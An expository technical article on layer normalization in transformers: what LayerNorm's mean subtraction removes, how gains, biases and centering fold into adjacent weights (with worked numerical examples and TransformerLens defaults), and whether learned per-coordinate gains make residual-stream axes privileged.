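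An earlier version of the paper under the same title, by Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), gives the mean and standard deviation for each model. The last column below shows the standard deviation expected for independent random vectors, $1/\sqrt d$ radians.

| Model | Width $d$ | Normalization | Angle to $\mathbf 1$ (degrees) | Spread by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | LayerNorm | 101.48 ± 3.20 | 1.43 |
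| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 2,048 | LayerNorm | 89.63 ± 1.84 | 1.27 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | LayerNorm | 89.88 ± 1.84 | 1.27 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4,096 | LayerNorm | 88.74 ± 1.68 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | LayerNorm | 89.27 ± 1.58 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | RMSNorm | 89.47 ± 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | RMSNorm | 90.01 ± 0.15 | 0.90 |

The mean angle is close to 90 degrees except in GPT-2 XL. This is weak evidence, because the angle between random vectors also averages 90 degrees. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

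The spread is more informative. In the four other LayerNorm models it is about 1.5 to 1.9 times the chance value, so their vectors have a somewhat larger component along $\mathbf 1$ than random vectors would, though it is still tiny. In GPT-J, the figures imply that this component makes up about 0.13% of the squared length, compared with 0.02% by chance. In GPT-2 XL it makes up about 4%, roughly 70 times the chance level, but removing it by centering shortens the vectors by only about 2%.

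The two Llama models have a spread of only a sixth of the chance value, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their hidden vectors avoid the all-ones direction. If a model's hidden vectors point in similar directions, they make similar angles with any fixed vector, which shrinks the spread. A better baseline is the angle between the same hidden vectors and a random direction. The 2026 paper adds this comparison for two random vectors, one as long as $\mathbf 1$ and one of a different length (which can't affect an angle), and Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference from $\mathbf 1$. Two directions are a small sample, but the result fits the theory, since RMSNorm's division gives $\mathbf 1$ no special role.

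They also trained GPT-2-style models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm, on the same data and with the same settings. The angles averaged about 90 degrees at every checkpoint for both. This shows that the all-ones direction stays ordinary during training, but the comparison didn't measure how well the models predicted text, so it doesn't show whether centering helps a model learn.

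It is also hard to draw conclusions from the LayerNorm models because no layer in them can read the all-ones component. The loss doesn't depend on this component, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream has no part along $\mathbf 1$, so training doesn't directly push the model to store anything useful there or to keep the component small. The large component in GPT-2 XL could therefore be a by-product of training that never affected what any layer computed, which limits what we can conclude from that exception. It would matter if someone deleted the centering step and changed nothing else, because the reading weights would then receive an input that was absent during training.

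The measurements indicate that centering removes very little in most of these models, but they don't establish that it is redundant. A small component can still carry information, since every direction in a wide stream holds only a small share of the total length. Almost any single direction would look dispensable by the same measurements, and may in fact be dispensable.

### Does centering help a model learn?

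Centering doesn't expand the set of functions a transformer can represent. Brody and colleagues note that $M$ is linear, so an earlier linear layer could apply it instead. They argue that centering makes some functions easier to learn.

An attention layer scores each earlier token by taking the inner product of a query vector and that token's key vector. If we fold the key matrix into the query, each key is just the normalized input. With LayerNorm, every key is then perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$, so a query parallel to $\mathbf 1$ gives every key a score of zero, and attention weights all the tokens equally.

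Equal averaging is useful for finding the most common item in a list. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with $d=8$ and one attention head to predict the most frequent token type in sequences of 50 tokens drawn from 20 types. They trained it with and without centering, using 10 random seeds. Both versions learned the task, but the one without centering needed three times as many steps. With centering, the queries turned toward $\mathbf 1$ during training, as the explanation predicts.

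This is good evidence about a very small model. A model without centering can also attend equally to everything, for instance by making its queries zero, so centering's advantage is that training finds a solution faster. Centering removes one direction, which is an eighth of the space at $d=8$ but a negligible part of it at $d=4096$. Brody and colleagues report that the effect is less evident in larger models, which they think can find other ways to compute a majority.

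(They tested the division as well. A key that lies inside the region enclosed by the other keys can never get the highest attention score. In a four-layer language model with $d=8$ and no division, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer had this problem. Division puts all keys on a sphere, where no point lies inside the region enclosed by the others, and the share fell to zero.)

*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence for centering. In MLPs trained to classify small images, LayerNorm kept the length of the last layer's input in a narrower range than RMSNorm did. A transformer trained on a small translation dataset did worse with RMSNorm after the first 100 of 1,000 epochs, and RMSNorm was less stable across five seeds on a news classification task. The paper's other results favor centering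 less. On a 100-class image task, LayerNorm reached 57.27% accuracy and RMSNorm 57.08%, a smaller gap than the variation between RMSNorm runs.

These experiments are small, and Zhang and Sennrich's original comparisons showed little difference in quality between LayerNorm and RMSNorm. The success of open language models that use RMSNorm makes a large benefit from mean subtraction unlikely at scale. It doesn't rule out a small benefit, because there is usually no otherwise identical LayerNorm model to compare with a strong RMSNorm model.

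Brody and colleagues end by asking why the removed direction should be $\mathbf 1$ and not a learned vector that differs from layer to layer. The symmetry argument gives a partial answer. If every layer removed the same vector $u$, one rotation of the whole stream could turn $u$ into the all-ones direction, giving an ordinary LayerNorm transformer that computes the same function. So without gains, the choice of $\mathbf 1$ is arbitrary. Removing a different vector in each layer would be a real change, because no single rotation can send several different directions to $\mathbf 1$. The next layer could then read a component that the previous layer's normalization removed from its own input.

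## How are centering, gains and biases folded into neighbouring weights?

The division is the only nonlinear step in LayerNorm. Mean subtraction, gains and the bias are all linear up to a constant, as are the matrices on either side of the layer, so one can merge, or "fold", these steps into the matrices without changing the model's output. Elhage and colleagues left LayerNorm out of their equations in 2021 on the grounds that it merges into adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". That scaling is the division, which cannot be folded because it depends on the input.

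### The procedure

Write $G$ for the diagonal matrix with the gains $g_1, \dots, g_d$ on its diagonal, $b$ for the normalization bias, and $M$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean. Each normalization layer has its own $G$ and $b$. For a pre-norm model with LayerNorm, the replacements are:

| Part of the model | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ | $W_{\text{in}}G$ |
| Bias $b_{\text{in}}$ added after it | $b_{\text{in}} + W_{\text{in}}b$ |
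| Token or position embedding $e$ | $Me$ |
| Writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ | $MW_{\text{out}}$ |
| Bias $b_{\text{out}}$ added after it | $Mb_{\text{out}}$ |
| LayerNorm | division by the root mean square |

The unembedding absorbs the gains and bias of the final normalization. An attention layer's query, key and value matrices share one normalization layer, so each absorbs the same gains.

The replacements for the reading side follow from multiplying out the brackets. If $n$ is the vector after centering and division, then

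$$W_{\text{in}}(Gn + b) + b_{\text{in}} = (W_{\text{in}}G)\,n + (W_{\text{in}}b + b_{\text{in}})$$

In practice, $W_{\text{in}}G$ multiplies column $i$ of the reading matrix by $g_i$. If the layer has no bias of its own, folding creates one.

On the writing side, $MW_{\text{out}}$ subtracts each column's mean from that column. A column is a vector that the layer can add to the stream, such as the writing weights of one MLP neuron. The stream in the new model is then $Mx$ wherever it was $x$ in the old one. This is true after the embedding and stays true after each layer because $Mx + MF(x) = M(x + F(x))$, where $F(x)$ is what the layer adds in the old model. Without its gains and bias, LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to $Mx$. Since the stream is already $Mx$, RMSNorm with the same epsilon gives exactly the same result as LayerNorm did in the old model.

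The centering can also be folded into the reading matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) does this by combining gains and centering in one matrix that multiplies the next layer's weights. The layer still has to compute a mean, however, because it divides by the standard deviation of $x$. LayerNorm reduces to division by the norm only when the centering is folded into the weights that write to $x$.

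For an RMSNorm model, the only step is to multiply the reading matrices by the gains. Centering the writing matrices would change the model, because RMSNorm does not remove the component along the all-ones direction.

### A worked example

The stream is again $(1,3,3,9)$, and the normalization has gains $(1,1,2,1)$ and bias $(0.5,0,0,0)$. The layer is an MLP with a single ReLU neuron and no biases.

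| Step | Original model | Folded model |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (1, 3, 3, 9) | (−3, −1, −1, 5) |
| Centering | (−3, −1, −1, 5) | no such step |
| Division by 3 | (−1, −0.33, −0.33, 1.67) | (−1, −0.33, −0.33, 1.67) |
| Gains and bias | (−0.5, −0.33, −0.67, 1.67) | no such step |
| Reading weights | (2, 0, 3, 3) | (2, 0, 6, 3) |
| Neuron's bias | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron's value | 2 | 2 |
| Writing weights | (5, 1, 1, −3) | (4, 0, 0, −4) |
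| Output of the layer | (10, 2, 2, −6) | (8, 0, 0, −8) |
| Stream after the addition | (11, 5, 5, 3) | (5, −1, −1, −3) |
| Next centering and division | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1) | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1) |

The gain of 2 doubles the third reading weight, and the normalization bias becomes a neuron bias of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The two models' streams differ by $4(1,1,1,1)$ at first and then by $6(1,1,1,1)$, but the next layer receives the same normalized vector in both models.

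An optional further simplification is to subtract the mean of the folded reading weights, 2.75, from each of them. The normalized vector has zero mean, so the resulting weights $(-0.75, -2.75, 3.25, 0.25)$ still give the neuron a value of 2.

### A LayerNorm model is an RMSNorm model with one dimension fewer

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, proved that every pre-norm LayerNorm transformer is equivalent to an RMSNorm transformer whose residual stream has zero mean. They center the embeddings and the writing matrices, then replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, as above. They leave out gains and biases because the next layer can absorb them.

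The converted model's residual stream sums to zero, while the stream of an ordinary RMSNorm model such as Llama isn't constrained to do so. Both models can use the same inference code. The conversion also works in reverse, since putting LayerNorm back into a zero-mean RMSNorm model gives the same outputs.

A vector whose entries sum to zero contains a redundant number, since the last entry is minus the sum of the others. Jiang and colleagues drop it and store the stream in $d-1$ dimensions. Their compressed normalization, CRMSNorm, takes the shorter vector $y$ and recovers the missing entry when it computes the divisor:

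$$\text{CRMSNorm}(y) = \frac{y}{\sqrt{\frac1d\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d-1} y_i^2 + \big(\sum_{i=1}^{d-1} y_i\big)^2\Big) + \epsilon}}$$

In the example, we drop the last entry of $(-3,-1,-1,5)$ to get $(-3,-1,-1)$. The sum of squares still includes the dropped entry's 25, so it is $11 + 25 = 36$ and the divisor is still 3. We subtract the last reading weight from the others and then drop it, so $(2,0,6,3)$ becomes $(-1,-3,3)$. The inner product of these weights with the normalized vector $(-1,-0.33,-0.33)$ is 1, and adding the bias gives 2 as before.

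CRMSNorm doesn't commute with every rotation of the $d-1$ stored numbers, because its divisor doesn't depend only on the length of the shorter vector. For instance, flipping the sign of the first number changes the divisor from 3 to 1.73. We can avoid this by first rotating the stream so that the all-ones direction lies along the last axis. The last entry is then always zero, and dropping it leaves the length unchanged. This turns the folded LayerNorm model into an ordinary RMSNorm model of width $d-1$, apart from a constant factor of $\sqrt{d/(d-1)}$ in the reading weights and a matching change to epsilon, so every rotation of its stream is a symmetry.

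Dropping a dimension has little practical benefit. It saves only $1/d$ of the memory, and GPUs often handle widths such as 4,095 more slowly than 4,096. Most of the gain comes from skipping the mean subtraction. In vision transformers, where LayerNorm took 12% to 18% of the computation, Jiang and colleagues cut inference time by 1% to 9% with the zero-mean RMSNorm version. Small versions of GPT-3 gained up to 10%, but in GPT-3 XL and larger models normalization took less than 1% of the time, so little could be saved.

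Rounding makes the equivalence slightly inexact, because the entries of the stream no longer sum to exactly zero. Even so, when Jiang and colleagues converted a large pretrained vision transformer, its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, didn't change.

### Which LayerNorms can be folded?

Jiang and colleagues' proof depends on the pre-norm layout, but Guo and colleagues extend it to arbitrary networks. They call a LayerNorm foldable if RMSNorm would give the same output for every input under a suitable constraint on the preceding weights. They require each column of the preceding weight matrix to sum to zero, which they enforce by subtracting the column means.

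To find out whether a LayerNorm qualifies, they trace its input backwards through the network:

- At a linear layer, the search stops successfully, since centering the layer's weights gives its output zero mean. Convolutions count as linear layers.
- Multiplication by a single number preserves a zero mean, so the search continues to whatever came before.
- At a residual addition, the search has to succeed on every branch.
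- A layer whose output always has zero mean needs no change.
- Anything else, such as a ReLU or a softmax, makes the search fail.

Guo and colleagues call the graph formed by these paths the zero-mean graph, and the LayerNorm is foldable if every path ends successfully. Concatenation fails because LayerNorm subtracts one mean from the joined vector, whereas centering the parts separately subtracts two different means, even though the result still has zero mean.

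A pre-norm transformer meets the condition easily, because its stream is a sum of embeddings and linear-layer outputs, and every layer normalizes the stream before using it. The normalization matters because centering a matrix would change the model if another part of the network used the matrix's output without first removing the mean.

Guo and colleagues' algorithm avoids a separate search for each LayerNorm. It goes through the network once from input to output and records, for each intermediate vector, whether its mean can be removed in advance and which matrices would need centering. It found that all the LayerNorms in GPT-2, BERT, ViT, Phi, BLOOM and OPT were foldable, as were most of those in VMamba, a vision model that isn't a transformer. (Where the search fails, one can also insert an explicit centering step, which pays off if it makes several later LayerNorms foldable.)

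Converting GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM, OPT and Phi made inference about 2% to 12% faster on one A100 GPU processing two 1,024-token sequences at a time. Guo and colleagues had estimated a saving of 50% to 80% on the normalization step alone, and 4% to 7% overall. Jiang and colleagues' GPT-3 results suggest that these percentages may not hold for much larger models, where matrix multiplication takes up more of the time.

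Centering can't always be folded exactly into the weights during training. Many models train with dropout, which sets random entries to zero, so a layer's output no longer sums to zero even if its weights do. On the small translation task where plain RMSNorm had trailed LayerNorm, RMSNorm with centered weights performed between the two. Guo and colleagues recommend converting only after training if the model must stay exactly the same.

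### TransformerLens and its defaults

TransformerLens is a Python library that researchers use to inspect and edit the internal vectors of language models. Until version 3, its standard loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, folded weights automatically, so many published analyses describe folded models. Two of its settings correspond to the procedure above:

- `fold_ln` multiplies the gains into the reading matrices and moves the normalization bias into the next bias. For LayerNorm models it also centers the reading weights. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the reference for these functions, specifies that bias folding and centering should be off for RMSNorm.
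- `center_writing_weights` subtracts the mean from the embeddings and the writing matrices.

A third default, `center_unembed`, is easy to confuse with centering for LayerNorm. It subtracts the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary from each token's unembedding vector. This shifts every next-token score at a given position by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

The library also moves attention's value biases into the attention layer's output bias. Attention weights sum to 1, so adding a constant to every value vector adds a constant to the output. After both steps, the part of the normalization bias that went into the value vectors is a fixed vector that the attention layer adds to the stream at every position.

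*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, April 17, 2026) announced a new loader, `TransformerBridge`, which keeps the weights exactly as Hugging Face distributes them. To get folded and centered weights, users must call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. The old loader still works in version 3 and still folds by default, so two researchers can load GPT-2 with the same release and get different weights. Larson expects the next major version to remove the old loader.

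TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends folded weights for measuring the length of the residual stream and for attributing next-token scores to individual layers. It warns that raw weights give wrong attributions. This happens because multiplying a layer's output by the raw unembedding leaves out the final gains. Applying those gains by hand gives correct attributions from raw weights too.

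The same page recommends raw weights for comparing scores with the Hugging Face version, on the grounds that folding changes the weights. But folding leaves the scores unchanged except for rounding. The larger discrepancy comes from `center_unembed`, which shifts the scores without changing the probabilities. The conversion overwrites the weights in memory, so the model must be reloaded to recover the raw ones.

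Rounding can cause errors when folding weights in models stored in 16-bit formats, and TransformerLens warns against folding at that precision. In vLLM's library for compressing models before deployment, the *llmcompressor.modeling* module converts the weights to a higher precision, multiplies in the gains, and converts them back. It then sets the stored gains to 1, so the normalization layer stays in place and only divides. Brevitas, a compression library from the chipmaker AMD, similarly merges the gains and converts LayerNorm to RMSNorm before it rotates a model.

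### What folding changes for an analyst

Folding preserves what the model computes but changes the weights, which many analyses use directly. The neuron in the worked example has reading weights of length 4.69 before folding and 7 afterwards. Also centering the weights reduces their length to 4.33. Someone ranking neurons by the length of their reading weights could get a different order in each version.

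Angles change too. Suppose a second neuron has raw reading weights $(3,0,-2,0)$, which are perpendicular to the first neuron's $(2,0,3,3)$. After folding in the gains, the weights are $(3,0,-4,0)$ and $(2,0,6,3)$, with a cosine similarity of $-0.51$. Centering both brings it to $-0.71$. (Centering matters this much only because there are four dimensions, but the gains can matter a lot at any width.)

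The folded weights are better for such comparisons. Doubling a gain and halving the matching column in every matrix that reads from it leaves the function unchanged, so the lengths and angles of raw reading weights partly reflect an arbitrary split between the gain and the matrix. Folding multiplies the two together, and the product doesn't depend on the split. In a LayerNorm model, centering also removes an arbitrary multiple of the all-ones vector from each reading row.

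Using raw weights instead of folded ones can reverse a conclusion about whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Analysts often estimate a neuron's effect on one in a later layer by taking the inner product of the first neuron's writing weights and the second's reading weights. Suppose the later neuron and its normalization layer have the same weights, gains and bias as in the example. The raw weights give $(5,1,1,-3)\cdot(2,0,3,3) = 4$, which suggests that the first neuron excites the second. The folded weights give $(4,0,0,-4)\cdot(2,0,6,3) = -4$, which has the correct sign, because the later neuron's value falls from 2 to $-0.67$ when the first neuron writes to the stream. The divisor is 3 both times, so the whole drop comes from the weights.

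Comparisons of whole matrices are affected in the same way. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) folds LayerNorm's gains and biases into the attention heads' weights before comparing the subspaces associated with the weights of different heads.

If a model shares one matrix between embedding and output, folding splits it into two. Many models save memory by using the same vector $e$ to embed a token and to score it as the next token. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 do this, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 keep two separate matrices. In a model that shares them, folding leaves the embedding as $e$ (or $Me$ with LayerNorm), but multiplies each entry of the output vector by the final gain for that coordinate. The two vectors are no longer equal, so the folded model has to store both,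 which adds 262 million numbers for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 2,048.

Rotation alone wouldn't require separating the two matrices, because it turns both copies of $e$ into $Qe$. The final gains do require it, unless they are all equal. Code that folds the gains into a shared matrix in place would corrupt the model by scaling the embeddings as well. To prevent this, the function that folds RMSNorm and rotates a model in AIMET, Qualcomm's compression toolkit, stops with an error if the two matrices are still shared.

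A folded model can also respond differently to further training. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to each. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that in a LayerNorm model, any part of a writing matrix's update along the all-ones direction has no effect. After conversion to RMSNorm, that part can affect later layers, so the same kind of update can produce a different set of functions. Folding the gains matters for PiSSA, a LoRA variant that splits each weight matrix into a trained part and a frozen part, because multiplying the columns by unequal gains changes the split. Jiang and colleagues' training method avoids the problem by running the converted model but applying each update to the original LayerNorm weights, then converting them again.

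## Do learned gains make the coordinates special?

The division in a normalization layer favors no direction, and mean subtraction favors one direction but no coordinate. The remaining parts, the learned gains and the bias, each have one number per coordinate, but only the gains restrict rotation. How much this matters depends on whether the gains must stay in a separate vector or can be folded into the weight matrices that follow.

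### A rotated bias is a bias, but rotated gains may not be gains

Write $n(x)$ for the vector after the division, $G$ for the diagonal matrix of gains and $b$ for the bias. The layer returns $G\,n(x) + b$. If the stream becomes $y = Qx$, the new layer has to return the old output multiplied by $Q$. Since $n(x) = Q^\top n(y)$, this is

$$Q\big(G\,n(x) + b\big) = (QGQ^\top)\,n(y) + Qb$$

The new bias $Qb$ is always valid, because a bias can be any list of $d$ numbers. The new gain matrix $QGQ^\top$ is valid only if it is diagonal, because a gain vector specifies only the diagonal entries.

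Take gains $(2,1)$, no bias, and the stream $(3,4)$, which becomes $(0.6,0.8)$ after division by its norm. Applying the gains gives $(1.2,0.8)$, and a quarter turn then gives $(-0.8,1.2)$. If the quarter turn comes first, the gains turn $(-0.8,0.6)$ into $(-1.6,0.6)$, so the two operations don't commute. A quarter turn swaps the two axes and reverses one of them, so swapping the gains too restores the original result. Gains of $(1,2)$ turn $(-0.8,0.6)$ into $(-0.8,1.2)$.

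No such repair exists for the rotation that sends $(3,4)$ to $(5,0)$. The new layer should return the rotated version of $(1.2,0.8)$, which is $(1.36,-0.48)$. But after the division the new stream is $(1,0)$, and gains can only turn that into $(g_1,0)$. The matrix that would do the job is

$$QGQ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

For general gains, the off-diagonal entry is $-0.48\,(g_1 - g_2)$, which is zero when the gains are equal and small when they are nearly equal. *A Categorical Atlas* similarly notes that, when the gains stay fixed, a diagonal gain matrix and a rotation don't generally commute unless all the gains are the same.

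A bias is a point, and rotating it gives another point. Gains stretch a sphere into an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the coordinate axes. A rotation usually tilts this ellipsoid, and a tilted ellipsoid can't be represented by a gain vector. At $d = 4096$, a gain vector has 4,096 numbers, while a general ellipsoid takes about 8.4 million.

### Which changes of coordinates survive

Sweeney works out which rotations an entire transformer allows if the gains stay in their own vectors. Reading and writing matrices may absorb the rotation, but not the gains. The proof for RMSNorm is short. If $G' = QGQ^\top$ is diagonal, then $G'Q = QG$, and comparing the entries in row $i$ and column $j$ gives

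$$(g'_i - g_j)\,Q_{ij} = 0$$

So $Q_{ij}$ can be nonzero only where the new gain $g'_i$ equals the old gain $g_j$. If the old gains are all different, each row of $Q$ has at most one nonzero entry. The rows of a rotation have length 1, so that entry is 1 or $-1$, and no two rows can use the same column. $Q$ is therefore a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and may flip their signs. (The same lemma appears in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), where it serves to show that a rotation destroys a certain diagonal pattern.)

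Reordering the coordinates reorders their gains in the same way, but flipping a coordinate's sign leaves its gain unchanged, because flipping the sign before multiplying by the gain has the same effect as flipping it afterwards.

A transformer has many normalization layers, and the same rotation has to work for all of them. It can mix two coordinates only if their gains equal each other in every layer. Suppose one layer has gains $(2,2,1)$ and another has $(1,3,3)$. The first allows rotations that mix coordinates 1 and 2, and the second allows rotations that mix 2 and 3, but no rotation that mixes coordinates works for both layers.

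For LayerNorm, mean subtraction adds the condition that $Q$ sends the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. A signed permutation does this only if all its signs are the same, so it can reorder the coordinates and flip either all of their signs or none. Flipping them all also reverses the sign of the normalization bias. Sweeney's RMSNorm result rules out every rotation except signed permutations, whereas the LayerNorm result only identifies which signed permutations work.

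Folding the gains restores every rotation for RMSNorm, and folding the mean subtraction as well does the same for LayerNorm.

Sweeney also checked whether real models meet the condition on the gains, by comparing the exact stored values in five public models.

| Model | Normalization layers | Most coordinates sharing a gain in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33 | 345 of 2,048 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 33 | 308 of 2,048 |
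| SmolLM2-360M | 65 | 124 of 960 |
| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 65 | 108 of 960 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 45 | 2 of 2,048 |

In four of the five models, coordinates within a layer often have equal gains, probably because 16-bit formats can represent few distinct values. No pair of coordinates has equal gains in every layer, so the theorem applies to all five models. The models come from only three families, but a pair with equal gains across dozens of layers would be surprising in any trained model.

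This check shows that the gains break the symmetry, but not how strongly they favor the axes. That depends on how unequal the gains are, and the check only counts exact ties. Gains of 1.00 and 1.01 count as different, even though ignoring that difference would hardly change the layer's output.

### What happens to results that name coordinates

A signed permutation leaves a model's predictions unchanged but renumbers its coordinates, so anything that refers to coordinates by number must change too. Sweeney tested this with LoRA adapters that taught two models to classify the sentiment of film reviews. He applied a random signed permutation to each original model, then transferred the adapter to the permuted model in three ways.

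| Setting | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy, TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with its adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled model without an adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter reordered, signs flipped to match | 0.944 | 0.950 |

With the signs, the adapter works as before. The drop from 0.945 to 0.944 is one review out of 872, which rounding explains. Without the signs, the Qwen adapter is useless even though every weight is in the right place, because about half of the weights have the wrong sign and, on average, cancel the effect of the other half. Methods that align models only by reordering can therefore fail on RMSNorm models.

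Lists of important coordinates also depend on how the coordinates are labelled. Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to push a model towards some behavior. Sweeney computed steering vectors for sentiment, flattery and refusal in TinyLlama, then relabelled the model's coordinates and applied the same relabelling to the vectors. The vectors' effects changed by less than 0.00003. But the lists of each vector's ten largest coordinates before and after relabelling shared at most 0.05 entries on average, about as many as two random lists of ten from 2,048 coordinates would share.

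The relabelling in both experiments was artificial, whereas ordinary fine-tuning seems to mostly preserve the coordinates' numbering. When Sweeney matched coordinates by activation correlation, 96.2% of those in Qwen2.5-1.5B matched the coordinate with the same number in its mathematics-tuned version. For several pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the figure was 100%. An adapter trained on the mathematics-tuned model and copied unchanged to the base model reached 0.844 accuracy, compared with 0.549 without an adapter. A claim about a specific coordinate, such as coordinate 17, can therefore remain useful within one family of models.

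Coordinates rarely match between separate training runs. Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B on four collections of text and found that only 15 of 1,536 coordinates kept the same partner in the other model, and the same sign, across all four. These matches seem to be real. Where matched coordinates had opposite signs, pushing them in opposite directions produced changes in the two models' next-token scores with an average correlation of 0.19, compared with $-0.02$ when they were pushed in the same direction.

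The relabelling experiments use signed permutations, which map axes to axes, so the relabelled model has the same axes under different names. MLP neurons can also be reordered, and their axes stay privileged. The experiments therefore don't show that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary. Showing that requires a rotation that mixes the axes.

### Stored parameters or function?

Researchers agree on the algebra but describe its consequences differently. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, notes that the weights can absorb a rotation of the whole stream, but calls the per-coordinate gains a privileged object that cannot. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, first absorb the gains, then treat the rotation as a "global coordinate freedom of the residual stream". Theus and colleagues take the same approach.

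The second description is correct about the function that a model computes. For any rotation, there is an ordinary RMSNorm transformer that computes the same function in the rotated coordinates. It doesn't even need a new file format, because it can keep a vector of gains and set them all to 1. It can also keep the old gains if the reading weights compensate. Here is one neuron in the earlier example, with reading weights $(1,1)$ and the same rotation:

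| Step | Original | Rotated, gains set to 1 | Rotated, old gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the division | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gains | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| After the gains | (1.2, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Reading weights | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Neuron's value | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three neurons agree for every input because only the product of each gain and its reading weight affects the output. In the rotated versions this product is $(2,-1)$, which is the original $(2,1)$ after rotation. Sweeney's restriction comes from requiring the reading weights to absorb the rotation and nothing else. Sweeney states explicitly that the theorem concerns stored parameters and doesn't determine which models compute the same function.

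Models that use the same matrix for embedding and output are an exception, because folding the final gains into the output matrix makes it differ from the embedding matrix. If the two must stay the same, the only rotations possible are those that keep the final gains diagonal. This affects two of the three families in Sweeney's check, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2.

Some arguments that the axes are arbitrary rely on changes of basis that a real transformer doesn't allow. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can be equivalent even if none of their residual-stream coordinates match, because a change of basis can mix all of them. The proof applies to an idealized class of networks that allows every invertible change of basis. In a real transformer, normalization rules out most of these changes, and separate gains rule out most of the rest. The conclusion still holds for RMSNorm models,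 but only after folding the gains and restricting the change of basis to rotations.

The first description, on which gains do privilege the axes, concerns whether we can change the saved model's coordinates and have every stored number keep its role. This matters to someone who wants to edit only ten coordinates, since after a general rotation the same edit touches all of them. It also matters for resuming training, because AdamW keeps separate statistics for each weight, and a general rotation would mix them.

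Gains can affect training even without such an optimizer. Consider one neuron with reading weights $w$, and let $u_i = g_i w_i$ be the product that determines its value. A small step of plain gradient descent on both $g$ and $w$ changes $u_i$ by an amount proportional to

$$(g_i^2 + w_i^2)\,n_i$$

where $n$ is the normalized input. With every gain fixed at 1, the factor in brackets would be 1 for every coordinate, and the step would rotate along with the stream. With learned gains, each coordinate effectively has its own learning rate. In the table's example, the factors are 5 and 2 in all three versions, but they apply along different axes. The same step changes the neuron's value by 62% more in either rotated version than in the original. So models that compute the same function can diverge as soon as training continues.

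Training with gains can therefore distinguish the axes from other directions, but it doesn't follow that the axes represent anything meaningful. Something other than per-coordinate gains can also distinguish them, since Elhage and colleagues found outlier coordinates in a model with one gain shared by all coordinates.

### Do separately trained models end up with the same axes?

If gains tied a model's features tightly to the coordinate axes, we might expect two models with similar features to differ mainly by a signed permutation. If the axes were arbitrary, a general rotation would match the models better. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of the same architecture trained from different random weights compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. The evidence comes from activations in small models, up to Pythia-70m. The weights didn't line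 up as well, even after a search over the known symmetries.

Sweeney's comparison of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B gives limited support to this idea. On text not used for fitting, the best signed permutation predicted one model's activations from the other's less well than guessing the average. A general rotation did better but explained only about 15% of the variation, while an unrestricted linear map explained 47%. Neither a signed permutation nor a rotation relates these models well. The models are also different generations of Qwen, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when only the random starting weights differ.

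Oskin's experiments suggest that training can adapt to many choices of axes, and that the gains in different layers don't need to share one set, at least in small models. Oskin trained 12-layer models from scratch with a fixed rotation inserted partway through the residual stream, so the gains before and after the rotation stretched the stream along different axes. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality.

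Separately trained models nevertheless tend to agree slightly on their axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia-160M with a range of other language models. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation of one model's activations, and it was higher with the models' own axes in all 12 pairs. The best rotation the researchers found gave a much higher correlation than the models' own axes.

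The effect is close to zero before training and grows during training. We would expect this if the gains were responsible, since they normally all start at 1 and become unequal as the model trains. But the optimizer also acts throughout training, and every model in the comparison has a separate gain for each coordinate, so the result can't separate the influence of the gains from that of the optimizer.

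## Which placements of normalization keep the freedom to rotate?

In a pre-norm model, a reading matrix follows every normalization layer and can absorb its gains, so any rotation is still possible. Some widely used open models also normalize in places where no matrix follows. The gains there can't be absorbed, so the function the model computes depends on the choice of coordinate axes.

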